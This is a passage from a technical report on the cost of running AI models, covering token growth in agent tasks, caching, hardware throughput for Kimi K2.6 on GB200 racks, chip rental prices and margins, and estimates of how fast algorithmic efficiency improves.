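The provider can avoid most of the repeated work by caching, which means storing the model's intermediate results for earlier text. At each step, the model processes only the 3,000 new tokens in full and looks up the stored results for the rest. The table uses the prices per million tokens that Artificial Analysis (2026) listed for Claude Opus 5 in July: $5 for input, $6.25 for input that the provider also stores, $0.50 for stored input that the model reuses, and $25 for output.

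| Kind of token | Number | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 140,000 | $0.70 | $0.88 |
| Repeated input | 3,120,000 | $15.60 | $1.56 |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Total | 3,280,000 | $16.80 | $2.94 |

Caching makes the task almost six times cheaper, but repeated input is still the largest part of the cost. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5's costs. Stored input accounted for more tokens and more money than any other category in every phase of the work, from planning to final checks. Repeated input's share of the cost depends on the provider's prices. Claude Fable 5.1 costs twice as much as Opus 5 for new input and output, but only $0.25 per million tokens for stored input, after Anthropic cut that price from $1. At Fable 5.1's prices, caching would reduce the cost of the example from $33.60 to $3.53, and repeated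 input would make up less than a quarter of the reduced cost.

About 96% of the input in the example is repeated, which is close to the share that vLLM reports for AgentX. Longer tasks repeat more. With 80 steps instead of 40, output doubles to 40,000 tokens, while input rises about 3.5-fold to 11.3 million. This growth is quadratic when steps are of constant size, although Bai and colleagues call it exponential. Some systems limit the growth by replacing earlier steps with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues did so whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens.

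Agents often use more tokens without getting better results. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the most expensive of four runs on a problem typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In expensive runs, the agent more often reopened and re-edited the same files. Problems that human experts expected to take longer used more tokens on average, but the link was weak. About 7% of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour.

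These results are compatible with the rising scores that McFadyen and colleagues found at larger budgets, because the two studies measured different things. McFadyen and colleagues raised the number of tokens a model was allowed to use, which gives it more chances to succeed. Bai and colleagues compared runs that varied in length on their own, and a run often becomes long because the agent is stuck.

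### Different lengths for the same answer

Nous Research's test also included five questions that need no reasoning, such as the capital of Australia. Every model answered correctly, but reasoning models averaged hundreds of tokens per question. Most models with downloadable parameters used about four times as many tokens as the closed models that used the fewest, and the Magistral models, from the French company Mistral, used up to ten times as many. When asked which continent Brazil is on, DeepSeek's R1-0528 produced a paragraph that double-checked the answer and discussed whether the user had a school assignment and whether to mention the southern hemisphere. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b restated the question and gave the answer.

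Extra text is more likely to be useful on harder questions, but models still differ widely in how much they generate. For one AIME problem about the number of apples on six trees, Nous Research recorded an average of 3,104 reasoning tokens from R1-0528 and 268 from gpt-oss-120b. Both models found the right answer, but R1-0528 kept checking afterwards, while gpt-oss-120b wrote in short notes and checked less. Models also wasted tokens on a logic puzzle that the testers had made impossible to solve. It produced the longest chains of thought because models tried many solutions before giving up.

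*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) introduces YapBench, a benchmark that measures how much longer a model's answer is than the shortest answer human raters consider correct, clear and sufficient.

Leading closed models also differ in how many tokens they use per task. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same score on the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Astra wrote 27,000 tokens per task and Fable wrote 78,000. In a separate test of office work, Astra took 24 turns per task and Fable took 60. But Astra scored lower on that test than OpenAI's previous model, which took 45 turns.

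A model that uses fewer tokens can still cost more to run. According to *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 used 48 million tokens to complete an earlier version of the index in late 2025, while GPT-5.1 used 81 million. The Opus run still cost more, $1,498 compared with $859, because Anthropic charged more per token.

### Testing the 100,000-fold figure

Ord's figure covers only generated tokens, and testing it requires a starting token count for GPT-2. A task that takes a person a few seconds needs only a brief answer, so a reasonable guess is ten tokens of output and 50 in total, including the prompt. A 100,000-fold increase would then mean 1 million tokens of output, or 5 million in total.

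| Kind of work | Tokens written | Tokens read and written |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on a very short task (assumed) | 10 | 50 |
| Short chatbot exchange (Tom's Hardware) | | 200 to 2,000 |
| One competition mathematics problem (Nous Research) | 268 to over 30,000 | |
| One Intelligence Index task, two leading models of 2026 (Artificial Analysis) | 27,000 to 78,000 | |
| One programming session with an agent (from vLLM's medians) | about 19,000 | about 6.1 million |
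| Limits in large-budget tests (McFadyen and colleagues) | | 5 to 100 million |

The figures for the programming session are the median tokens per request multiplied by the median number of turns, so they are approximate. A session may also cover more than one task.

In ordinary use, the number of tokens written per task has grown much less than Ord's figure suggests. The programming session and the index tasks imply increases of roughly 2,000-fold to 8,000-fold. A million written tokens per task is plausible only for unusually expensive runs, such as a dozen parallel attempts of 80,000 tokens each. Ord may have meant such runs, because he was discussing METR's measurements, and METR lets its agents continue until using more tokens stops helping.

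The total token count is much closer to Ord's 100,000-fold increase. The programming session uses 6.1 million tokens, about 120,000 times the 50 assumed for GPT-2. But more than 96% of its input is text the model has already processed, and a provider with a good cache does not repeat that work. That leaves about 260,000 tokens that need full processing, about 5,000 times the GPT-2 figure. This is growth of a little over threefold a year from early 2019 to September 2026, compared with 5.2-fold for Ord's figure. If GPT-2's tasks took 500 tokens in total instead of 50, the rate would be about 2.3-fold. When caching works well, these lower growth rates are better inputs to the cost identity than Ord's 100,000-fold increase.

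## How serving a model turns size and tokens into dollars

The cost identity prices every token at the same rate, but a chip spends much longer on a token the model writes than on one it reads. The difference depends on how many customers share the chip, how long their contexts are, and what software the provider runs.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A chip can fetch parameters from memory and do arithmetic at the same time, so whichever takes longer determines the speed.

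Inference starts with prefill, when the model reads the prompt. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, the chip can process the tokens in parallel, fetching each parameter once and using it on thousands of tokens. The arithmetic takes far longer than the fetching, so the speed of prefill is limited by computation.

For each token, every attention layer calculates a key, which is used to determine how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information passed on to them. The chip keeps these keys and values in memory as the KV cache. When a provider discounts repeated input, it is reusing this cache.

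The model then writes its answer in a stage called decode, producing one token at a time because each token depends on the one before. For every new token, the chip fetches the parameters again and reads the KV cache of the whole context, but does only one token's worth of arithmetic. The arithmetic units are mostly idle, and memory bandwidth, the amount of data the chip can read per second, limits the speed.

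Providers reduce this waste by handling many requests together. The number of requests in progress at once is the batch size. In a batch of 100, the chip reads the parameters once and generates 100 tokens, one for each request. It still has to read 100 KV caches, because each request has its own context.

### Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 chips

Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch, published in May 2026, estimates these times for Kimi K2.6, a successor to Kimi K2 with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. The hardware is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips. At four bits per number, the rack can perform 720 × 10^15 operations a second, and it can read 576 terabytes from memory in the same time. Each user sends 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000. With a batch size of B, the times in milliseconds are:

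| Stage | Arithmetic | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill (8,000 tokens per user) | 1 × B | 0.9 + 0.0005 × B |
| Decode (1,000 tokens per user) | 0.5 × B | 868 + 0.5 × B |

Most of the prefill computation follows the rule of two FLOP per active parameter per token. One user's 8,000-token prompt takes 2 × 32 billion × 8,000, or about 5 × 10^14, operations, which the rack completes in 0.7 milliseconds. Attention takes the rest of the millisecond.

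The memory times follow from the model's size. At half a byte per parameter, the model occupies 500 gigabytes, which the rack can read in 0.9 milliseconds. The rack reads the model once during prefill and a thousand times during decode, once for each output token. In every decode step, it also reads about 280 megabytes of KV cache per user.

A provider can overlap the stages by starting the next batch's prefill on arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle during decode. The time for a batch is then the larger of total arithmetic time and total memory time:

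**time per batch ≈ the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B milliseconds**

The two are equal at about 870 users. Dividing the tokens written by the time per batch gives the throughput.

| Users at once | Time per batch | Output tokens per second, whole rack | Output tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 seconds | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 1.31 seconds | 667,000 | 766 |
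| 2,000 | 3.00 seconds | 667,000 | 333 |

Going from one user to 100 makes each answer only 6% slower, because the rack has to read the parameters anyway. Beyond about 870 users, arithmetic limits speed, and adding users slows everyone down without raising total output. This crossover is approximate because Epoch AI puts decode arithmetic at 0.3 milliseconds per user in one passage and 0.5 in another, and the lower figure would move the crossover to about 1,090 users. The table also understates the speed for a single user, since a small batch uses only some of the model's experts.

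These times help explain why output costs more than input. If the rack ran the two stages one after the other with 870 users, prefill would take 0.87 seconds for 7 million tokens and decode would take 1.3 seconds for 870,000, which is twelve times as long per token. Moonshot and Anthropic charge five times as much for output as for new input on Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5.

Real racks are slower than this because chips have to exchange data and some sit idle while others finish. Besides the 65% arithmetic utilisation mentioned earlier, Epoch AI's fit to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design, gave memory bandwidth at 30% of its maximum and a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step. Together these adjustments lowered the estimate for the rack from over 600,000 output tokens a second to about 400,000.

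The calibrated estimate requires at least 35 tokens a second per user, a speed Epoch AI considers barely acceptable. At that speed, 400,000 tokens a second would serve about 11,400 users. The crossover at 870 users therefore applies only to the idealised rack. A fixed delay per step makes larger batches worthwhile, because more users share the delay.

### From throughput to a cost per million tokens

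In December 2026, CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, charged $13.77 an hour for each GB200 chip on demand. At that price, a rack of 72 costs $991 an hour. It generates 1.44 billion output tokens an hour, so a million output tokens cost $0.69, which also covers reading 8 million input tokens. Spread over all 9 million tokens, the cost is about $0.08 per million.

Large customers pay much less than the on-demand price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that most rentals are private contracts of six months or longer, and that posted prices often change only after contract prices do. CoreWeave's on-demand price for an H100 is $8.07 an hour, about three times the $2.74 that H100s rented for in October. At the same discount, a GB200 would rent for about $4.70 an hour.

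SemiAnalysis puts the cost lower still. Its *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* assumes $1.86 per chip-hour for a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company) that owns its GB200s. Its *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* gives a retail rate of $2.60.

Throughput is at least as uncertain as rent. In tests with the same 8,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, SemiAnalysis measured 8,980 tokens per second per GB200 chip, counting both input and output, while each user received 64 output tokens per second. Epoch AI's estimate works out to 50,000 on the same count, more than five times as many. Part of the difference is probably that Epoch AI allows slower service. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the highest-throughput Kimi tests used systems much smaller than a full rack, so its estimate extrapolates beyond the data.

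The table gives the cost of a million output tokens, including the input that goes with them, at both throughputs.

| Cost per chip-hour | At Epoch AI's calibrated throughput | At SemiAnalysis' measured throughput |
|---|---|---|
| $13.77 (CoreWeave, on demand) | $0.69 | $3.83 |
| $4.70 (with the H100's discount) | $0.23 | $1.30 |
| $2.60 (SemiAnalysis, retail) | $0.13 | $0.72 |
| $1.86 (SemiAnalysis, hyperscaler) | $0.09 | $0.52 |

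The measured column is the safer guide to what providers achieved in 2026, though it may be too favourable. When a system uses separate chips for prefill and decode, SemiAnalysis sometimes divides the throughput by the number of chips in only one of the two groups.

Both throughputs also provide a check on the 10% utilisation in the report's opening example. At two FLOP per active parameter, the rack uses 32% of its maximum 4-bit arithmetic at Epoch AI's estimated throughput and about 6% at the measured throughput.

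### Faster answers cost more

A provider can give each user more tokens per second by putting fewer users on each chip, but then fewer users share the cost of reading the parameters. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200* measures this trade-off on the B200, a chip of the same generation. Its costs cover input and output together and assume $1.73 per chip-hour.

| Output tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, each chip | Cost per million tokens |
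|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4,732 | $0.10 |
| 50 | 3,449 | $0.14 |
| 75 | 2,265 | $0.21 |
| 100 | 1,510 | $0.32 |
| 150 | 485 | $0.99 |

Cost per token rises roughly in proportion to the speed at which the user receives tokens, up to 100 tokens a second. Going from 100 to 150 tokens a second triples the cost. The cost per token for the same model on the same type of chip can therefore differ tenfold, so the figure means little unless the speed is also given.

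### Longer contexts

Epoch AI also ran its model with longer prompts, keeping the output at 1,000 tokens. The combined output of all the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 falls from 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000 input tokens to 6 billion with 25,000 and 0.5 billion with 128,000. At CoreWeave's on-demand rent, the cost per million output tokens would rise from $0.69 to about $2.30 with 25,000 input tokens and about $28 with 128,000.

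Prompts that are 16 times longer reduce output 40-fold, mostly because the rack has more input to process. For every 1,000 tokens it generates, it processes 129,000 in total, about 14 times as many as with the shorter prompts. Each token also takes about 2.8 times as long on average, mainly because of the extra attention arithmetic. This arithmetic grows with the square of the prompt's length, while the KV cache grows only in proportion to it, so it takes fewer users to reach the arithmetic limit when prompts are longer. In the idealised model, that number falls from about 870 to 130 when the prompt grows to 25,000 tokens.

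These estimates assume the model processes every input token from scratch, but most of an agent's input is repeated text that the provider can cache. Caching eliminates most of the prefill, but decode still requires just as much cache reading, so the limit shifts back towards memory bandwidth.

Reuse also requires memory to hold the cache while the agent waits for its tools. Kimi K2.6 needs about 35 kilobytes per token, or 4.5 gigabytes for a context of 128,000 tokens. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) compared two kinds of Nvidia chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model. With 384 sessions in progress, the B300 system had room for the caches of 43 million tokens and had 91% of the input cached in the chips' own memory. The B200 system, whose chips have a third less memory, had 73% cached there even with only 196 sessions, and had to fetch nearly 20% from the server's ordinary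 memory, which is larger but slower.

Moving caches to ordinary memory, known as offloading, is often better than processing the text again. Quilici and colleagues describe one test in which it raised output by 82%. The benefit shrinks as more sessions compete for the slower connection. On the older H200 chips, heavy offloading made users wait unreasonably long.

### What the other serving techniques save

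Storing parameters in fewer bits reduces memory traffic and arithmetic time. An 8-bit version of Kimi K2.6 would occupy 1,000 gigabytes instead of 500, and the rack performs only half as many 8-bit operations per second as 4-bit ones. In Epoch AI's idealised model, switching from four bits to eight would halve throughput for a single user but reduce it by only about a third with thousands of users, because the attention arithmetic already runs at eight bits. The saving from using four bits therefore shrinks as contexts grow and attention takes up more of the time. Fewer bits also round each parameter more coarsely, which eventually makes the model worse.

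The KV cache can also be made smaller. Kimi K2.6 uses a method called multi-head latent attention, which stores one list of about 576 numbers per token in each layer. Without it, the model's 64 attention heads, each of which relates tokens in its own way, would need separate keys and values totalling about 16,000 numbers. With a cache that large, the rack could produce at most about 68,000 output tokens a second by the formulas above, roughly a tenth of the 667,000 it reaches with compression. Compression also roughly triples the arithmetic needed for attention during decode, so it is worthwhile only while memory reads, rather than arithmetic, limit speed.

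Speculative decoding lets the model produce several tokens each time it reads its parameters. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, keeping those that match what it would have produced. Epoch AI estimates that the best versions triple decode throughput at a given batch size. The overall gain is 1.6- to 2-fold because the technique doesn't speed up prefill. Checking a guess takes about as much arithmetic as generating a token, and the work on wrong guesses is wasted. The technique therefore stops raising throughput once arithmetic limits decode. This happens with fewer users than it would without speculative decoding, because each user adds several tokens to every pass.

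Overlapping prefill and decode helps most when arithmetic and memory take about the same time. With 870 users, it shortens a batch from 2.17 seconds to 1.31, a saving of 40%. With 100 users, it saves 10% because there is little prefill to overlap. With 10,000 users, it saves only 5% because the arithmetic units are already busy almost all the time.

Long prompts make the overlap harder to manage. Prefill for a steady stream of new prompts can repeatedly delay users who are already receiving answers. Developers of SGLang, an open-source program for running models, added a setting that forces decode steps between prefills. Quilici and colleagues report that it raised output by 141% in an agent test, but the median wait for the first token rose from 36.5 to 59 seconds.

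Some providers avoid the conflict by running prefill and decode on separate groups of chips and sending the KV cache from one to the other. Chip designers have also begun to make specialised chips. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) gives Nvidia's Rubin CPX as an early example and argues that agents vary too much in their ratio of computation to memory for one kind of chip to suit them all.

The savings from these techniques do not simply multiply, because one technique may remove the bottleneck that another was meant to relieve. Nvidia's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark* tested a combination on 24 GB200 chips, using programming sessions with contexts of about 200,000 tokens. Throughput per chip rose to about three times the baseline with speculative decoding, separate groups of chips, offloading, and sending each request to the chips that already held its cache. Nvidia sells the chips and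 the software, and the baseline already ran on its optimised program.

### Better chips

Epoch AI tracks hardware progress by dividing the peak performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. From 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the GB200.

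The long-run rate is similar. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the performance, which works out to 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is also a gain of 49% a year.

Peak performance is a poor measure of a chip that spends much of its time waiting for memory. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, by Epoch AI's Jason Li (2026), introduced an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines the index with sales data and reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

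Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so neither measures how fast costs are falling. Their ratio removes that growth and shows that, for each unit of 8-bit computing capacity, the world's chips could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Multiplied by the 49% gain in performance per dollar, this suggests that a dollar of chips buys about 2.6 times as much agent inference each year as the year before. The estimate is rough because it combines a three-year trend in purchases with a single year's change in capacity.

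Even a 2.6-fold improvement each year would not keep the cost of frontier tasks constant. Active parameters in the largest models have grown by an estimated 2 to 2.5 times a year, and the number of tokens per task that need full processing has grown about threefold a year. Together, these increase the computation per task six- to eightfold a year.

Customers who rent chips may also have to wait for the savings. The hourly rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the increase to demand for agents and a shortage of memory chips. CoreWeave's *Instance Pricing* listed the GB200 at $10.50 an hour in January 2026, and by December the company's price had risen by 31%. Customers who kept renting the same chips on demand during those months paid more per operation.

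### Why the price is not the cost

Several companies may add a margin before a token reaches the customer, starting with the chip designer. The price of a GB200 includes Nvidia's high margin. Google designs its own TPUs, and Epoch AI counts only what Google pays its manufacturing partners for them. On that basis, Epoch AI's figures show the TPU v6e offering more than three times as much peak performance per dollar as the GB200.

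A cloud company charges more than its own costs, and the markup depends on how scarce chips are. CoreWeave's on-demand price for a GB200 is more than seven times the hourly cost that SemiAnalysis estimates for a hyperscaler. Part of the difference pays for hours when nobody rents the chip.

The company that sells the tokens also has to pay for idle chips, staff, research and training, and may want a profit. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI earns a gross margin of 50% on its GPT models, meaning that half of the revenue is left after the cost of serving them. It also guesses that Moonshot sells Kimi K2.6 close to cost, at $4.00 per million output tokens plus a charge for input. The costs calculated above, which already include input, run from $0.09 to $3.83. The guess about Moonshot is plausible only if its costs are near the top of that range, or if it has less efficient chips or leaves many of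 them idle.

Speed makes margins even harder to infer. CoreWeave sells access to Kimi K2.6 for about $0.70 per million tokens, averaged over input and output, and delivers 205 tokens a second to each user on GB300 chips. SemiAnalysis calculates that a hyperscaler with the same chips would spend $0.06 per million tokens at 64 tokens a second and $0.83 at 141. At the lower cost, CoreWeave would keep more than 90% of its price, while at the higher cost it would lose money on every token. CoreWeave is probably more efficient at high speed than SemiAnalysis' test systems, because it trained its own 4-bit version of the model for use with speculative decoding. Its price may also be based on a different mix of input and output tokens than SemiAnalysis' costs.

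A price can therefore fall without any technical progress. A provider that lowered its gross margin from 50% to 20% could cut its prices by 37.5% with the same chips, software and model.

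## How much less computation a given capability needs

A company can also cut the cost of a task by switching to a smaller model that does the work equally well. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) compares two models from 2024 and reports that Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, while DeepSeek used 2.79 million on weaker chips to train DeepSeek-V3 and got similar or better results. DeepSeek's training took about one-eleventh of the chip time. DeepSeek-V3 also needs about one-eleventh of the arithmetic per token, because it has 37 billion active parameters instead of 405 billion. Some people doubt DeepSeek's account of its training, but anyone can check the parameter counts.

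### Efficiency in training

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency in training by how much computation a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance:

**efficiency gain = FLOP with the old method ÷ FLOP with the new method, for the same result**

If a level of capability that took 10^25 FLOP last year takes 2.5 × 10^24 this year, efficiency has risen fourfold. Cheaper chips don't affect this figure, because it is based on operations, not dollars.

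A developer can also keep the old budget and get a better model. With a fourfold gain, the result is as good as the old method would have produced with four times the computation. Researchers therefore speak of effective compute:

**effective compute = efficiency gain × training FLOP**

People usually call these gains algorithmic progress. According to a review in Epoch AI's newsletter, the name is misleading because much of the improvement probably comes from better training data.

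### From cheaper training to cheaper running

Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, a model with N parameters takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² FLOP to train, so:

**parameters = √(training FLOP ÷ 120)**

If the training computation needed for a given capability falls threefold in a year, the model can be √3, or about 1.7, times smaller, under the rule that model size grows with the square root of training computation. A tenfold fall makes it about 3.2 times smaller. Arithmetic per token falls by the same factor as the parameters, so running costs fall more slowly than training costs. A developer can shrink the model further by training it for longer than the rule specifies.

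Distillation is another way to make a small model perform like a large one. The developer trains the small model on the large one's output, which may be worked answers or the probabilities the large model gives to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the single token that came next in the original text. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's early language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, which reduced arithmetic per token about 1.7-fold. Training computation fell much further, to 3% of BERT's, but that figure excludes the computation used to train BERT itself, which had to be done first.

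### The baseline from 2012 to 2023

The most widely cited estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which uses more than 200 published results on WikiText and Penn Treebank, two standard collections of English text. It measures performance by prediction error, or loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the words that come next in the text.

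An ordinary scaling law predicts the error from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Ho and colleagues added two factors that grow exponentially with a model's publication date:

**error = E + A ÷ (N × parameter efficiency)^α + B ÷ (D × data efficiency)^β**

E is the error that would remain however large the model became. The researchers fitted the constants A, B, α and β to the data, along with the growth rates. The growth rates account for newer models making fewer errors than older ones with the same number of parameters trained on the same amount of text. Training computation is proportional to N × D, so multiplying the two efficiency factors gives the total gain.

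The computation needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. It therefore fell 2.8-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, which is usually rounded to threefold.

Added computation still improved performance more than better methods did. Epoch AI's summary attributes 60–95% of the improvement to larger models and more text, and 5–40% to new algorithms. It also reports that the share from algorithms fell after about 2018. Besiroglu told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that efficiency had probably improved at a steady rate while spending on computation accelerated.

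The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. A later calculation with updated data gave a range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's review. Models in which efficiency depends only on the date also assume that every developer is equally efficient at any given time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption can make an estimate of the growth rate too high or too low, in one case by as much as a factor of nine.

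### A much faster estimate for 2023 to 2025

In December 2025, Aaron Scher, a researcher in AI governance, published an estimate many times higher. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, combined Epoch AI's estimates of training computation with scores on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a score on the index, such as 30.
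2. Go through the models in order of release, and keep each one that reached the score with less training computation than any model before it.
3. Fit a line through those models on a logarithmic scale. Its slope gives the yearly fall in computation.
4. Repeat this for other scores and combine the slopes.

The computation needed for a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year, halving every 2.9 months. A weighted mean of the slopes, with weights that Scher chose by judgement, gave 57-fold, which he rounded to 60. He expected a fall of about 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

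The two averages differ mainly because of one score. The yearly falls ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, and the largest was for a score of 45. The line for that score starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an unusually large amount of computation. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. Methods did not improve that much in a week, although the line is still very steep without Grok 3. Leaving out the score of 45 and keeping the other weights lowers the weighted mean from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The median is the better summary because one extreme slope hardly affects it.

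Epoch AI's review notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly, but used around a fifth of the training computation. Continuing at that monthly rate would imply an implausible 5^12-fold, or about 244 million-fold, fall in a year.

As a check, Scher made a more ordinary comparison between two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the computation to train, and scored higher. It uses about 3 billion parameters per token, while the older model uses all 72 billion of its parameters. But the newer model was more expensive for customers to use, because it cost about the same per token and wrote many more tokens in its answers.

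### Catching up and going first

Scher measures what he calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly the computation needed for a given level of capability falls after a developer first reaches that level. This differs from progress at the frontier, which is how much further the leading developers can get with the same amount of computation by improving their methods.

To measure frontier progress directly, someone would have to train a model with, for example, the methods of 2023 and the budget of 2025. No developer has a reason to pay for that, so researchers train small models with old and new methods and extrapolate to large ones.

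Catching up to a capability level is probably easier than reaching it first. Later developers know that the level is possible, may know how the first developer reached it, and can train on an existing model's output (distillation). Epoch AI points out that distillation reduces the computation needed for a known level but does not raise the highest level a developer can reach with its largest budget. Catch-up progress matters to someone who wants a fixed task done more cheaply, while forecasting next year's best model requires the rate of progress at the frontier.

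Catch-up estimates also tend to count too little computation. For a distilled model, researchers usually count only the training of the small model and leave out the large model it learned from. Scher's figures mostly leave out post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, because developers rarely publish how much they do. Many closed models are missing from his data, so the first model it shows reaching a score may not have been the actual first or the most efficient.

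Reasoning models make the comparison harder still, because they can reach an old score with less training partly by doing more computation each time someone uses them. Scher scored them at their highest effort, when they write the most tokens. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the first reasoning models improved about as much on difficult science and mathematics questions as they would have with ten times the training computation. The extra computation during use offsets some of the saving in training by raising the customer's bill, as it did with Alibaba's two models.

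### Better data and benchmark scores

Ho and colleagues measured prediction error on ordinary text, while Scher measured scores on tests of mathematics, programming and other skills. Test scores can improve faster than prediction error. Training on carefully chosen mathematics problems makes a model better at mathematics, but not necessarily at predicting the next word of an encyclopedia article. Some developers also train specifically for well-known tests, and the resulting gains may not carry over to other work.

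Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effects of better data and better models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published design for an open model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models with different combinations, such as the 2019 design with the 2025 text, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

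At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. The 2019 data consisted of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections draw on much more of the web, and their makers filter it with programs trained to predict which pages will improve a model.

The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. If their effects multiply, the total gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is lower than the estimate of Ho and colleagues and far lower than Scher's. But 10^19 FLOP is about a ten-millionth of the computation in a frontier training run, and the experiment did not cover post-training or AI-generated text.

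Patel and Han expect the balance to be different for large models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits from training on only the best text, while a large one can learn from far more material of mixed quality. They also think better model designs have helped mainly by making very large training runs possible, a benefit that tests on small models cannot measure. Without these designs, training on huge numbers of chips tends to become unstable or run out of memory.

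### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some improvements save a larger share of computation in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts might reduce the computation needed by a factor of only 1.1 in a training run of 10^20 FLOP, but by a factor of 4 in one of 10^25 FLOP.

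The best experimental evidence comes from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compares the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM (long short-term memory) design. Epoch AI gives the results:

- At 10^15 FLOP, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an LSTM for the same prediction error.
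- At 3 × 10^16 FLOP, it needed 26 times less.

Computation rose 30-fold between these two points, and the Transformer's advantage grew about fourfold. On a logarithmic scale, that means:

**advantage ∝ (training FLOP)^0.42**

If this relationship continued to hold and training computation kept growing fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, the Transformer's advantage would roughly double each year (5^0.42 ≈ 2), even if nobody invented anything. A study that compares models by date would count this as algorithmic progress.

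Extrapolating the experiments to 10^23 FLOP implies a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold over the LSTM, or 2.23-fold a year. Most of the gain comes from the switch to the Transformer and Chinchilla's better division of computation between parameters and text. The other innovations that MIT FutureTech tested add up to a gain of less than tenfold, and most of them gave the same small benefit at every scale.

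The LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the total depends on extrapolating the trend over at least six more factors of ten. Other small experiments support the general pattern. Sanderson and colleagues found that improvements they expected to work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold in small models. Improvements they expected to need more computation made the smallest models worse but had little effect on the larger ones.

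Some algorithmic improvements save more computation in larger training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats these gains as weak evidence against predicting future progress from the past rate, because part of the measured progress would stop if training runs stopped growing. The gains may also be smaller for someone who only wants to reproduce an old capability. As methods improve, that capability needs a smaller training run, so these improvements save less.

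The estimates so far differ in what they hold fixed and which gains they include.

| Estimate | Performance held fixed | Gains included | Yearly fall in training computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | prediction error on general text | pretraining | 2.8-fold |
| MIT FutureTech, at 10^23 FLOP | prediction error | mainly model design and training method | 2.2-fold |
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | ten easy benchmarks | model design and public data, in small models | 1.9-fold |
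| Scher, 2023–2025 | Intelligence Index score | all of the above, distillation and some post-training | 16-fold (median), 57-fold (weighted mean) |

The review in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess that the computation needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. Its author says the guess might change from one day to the next. Tenfold a year would amount to a roughly million-fold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which the author finds hard to explain by changes in model design alone.

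### Similar rates with different meanings

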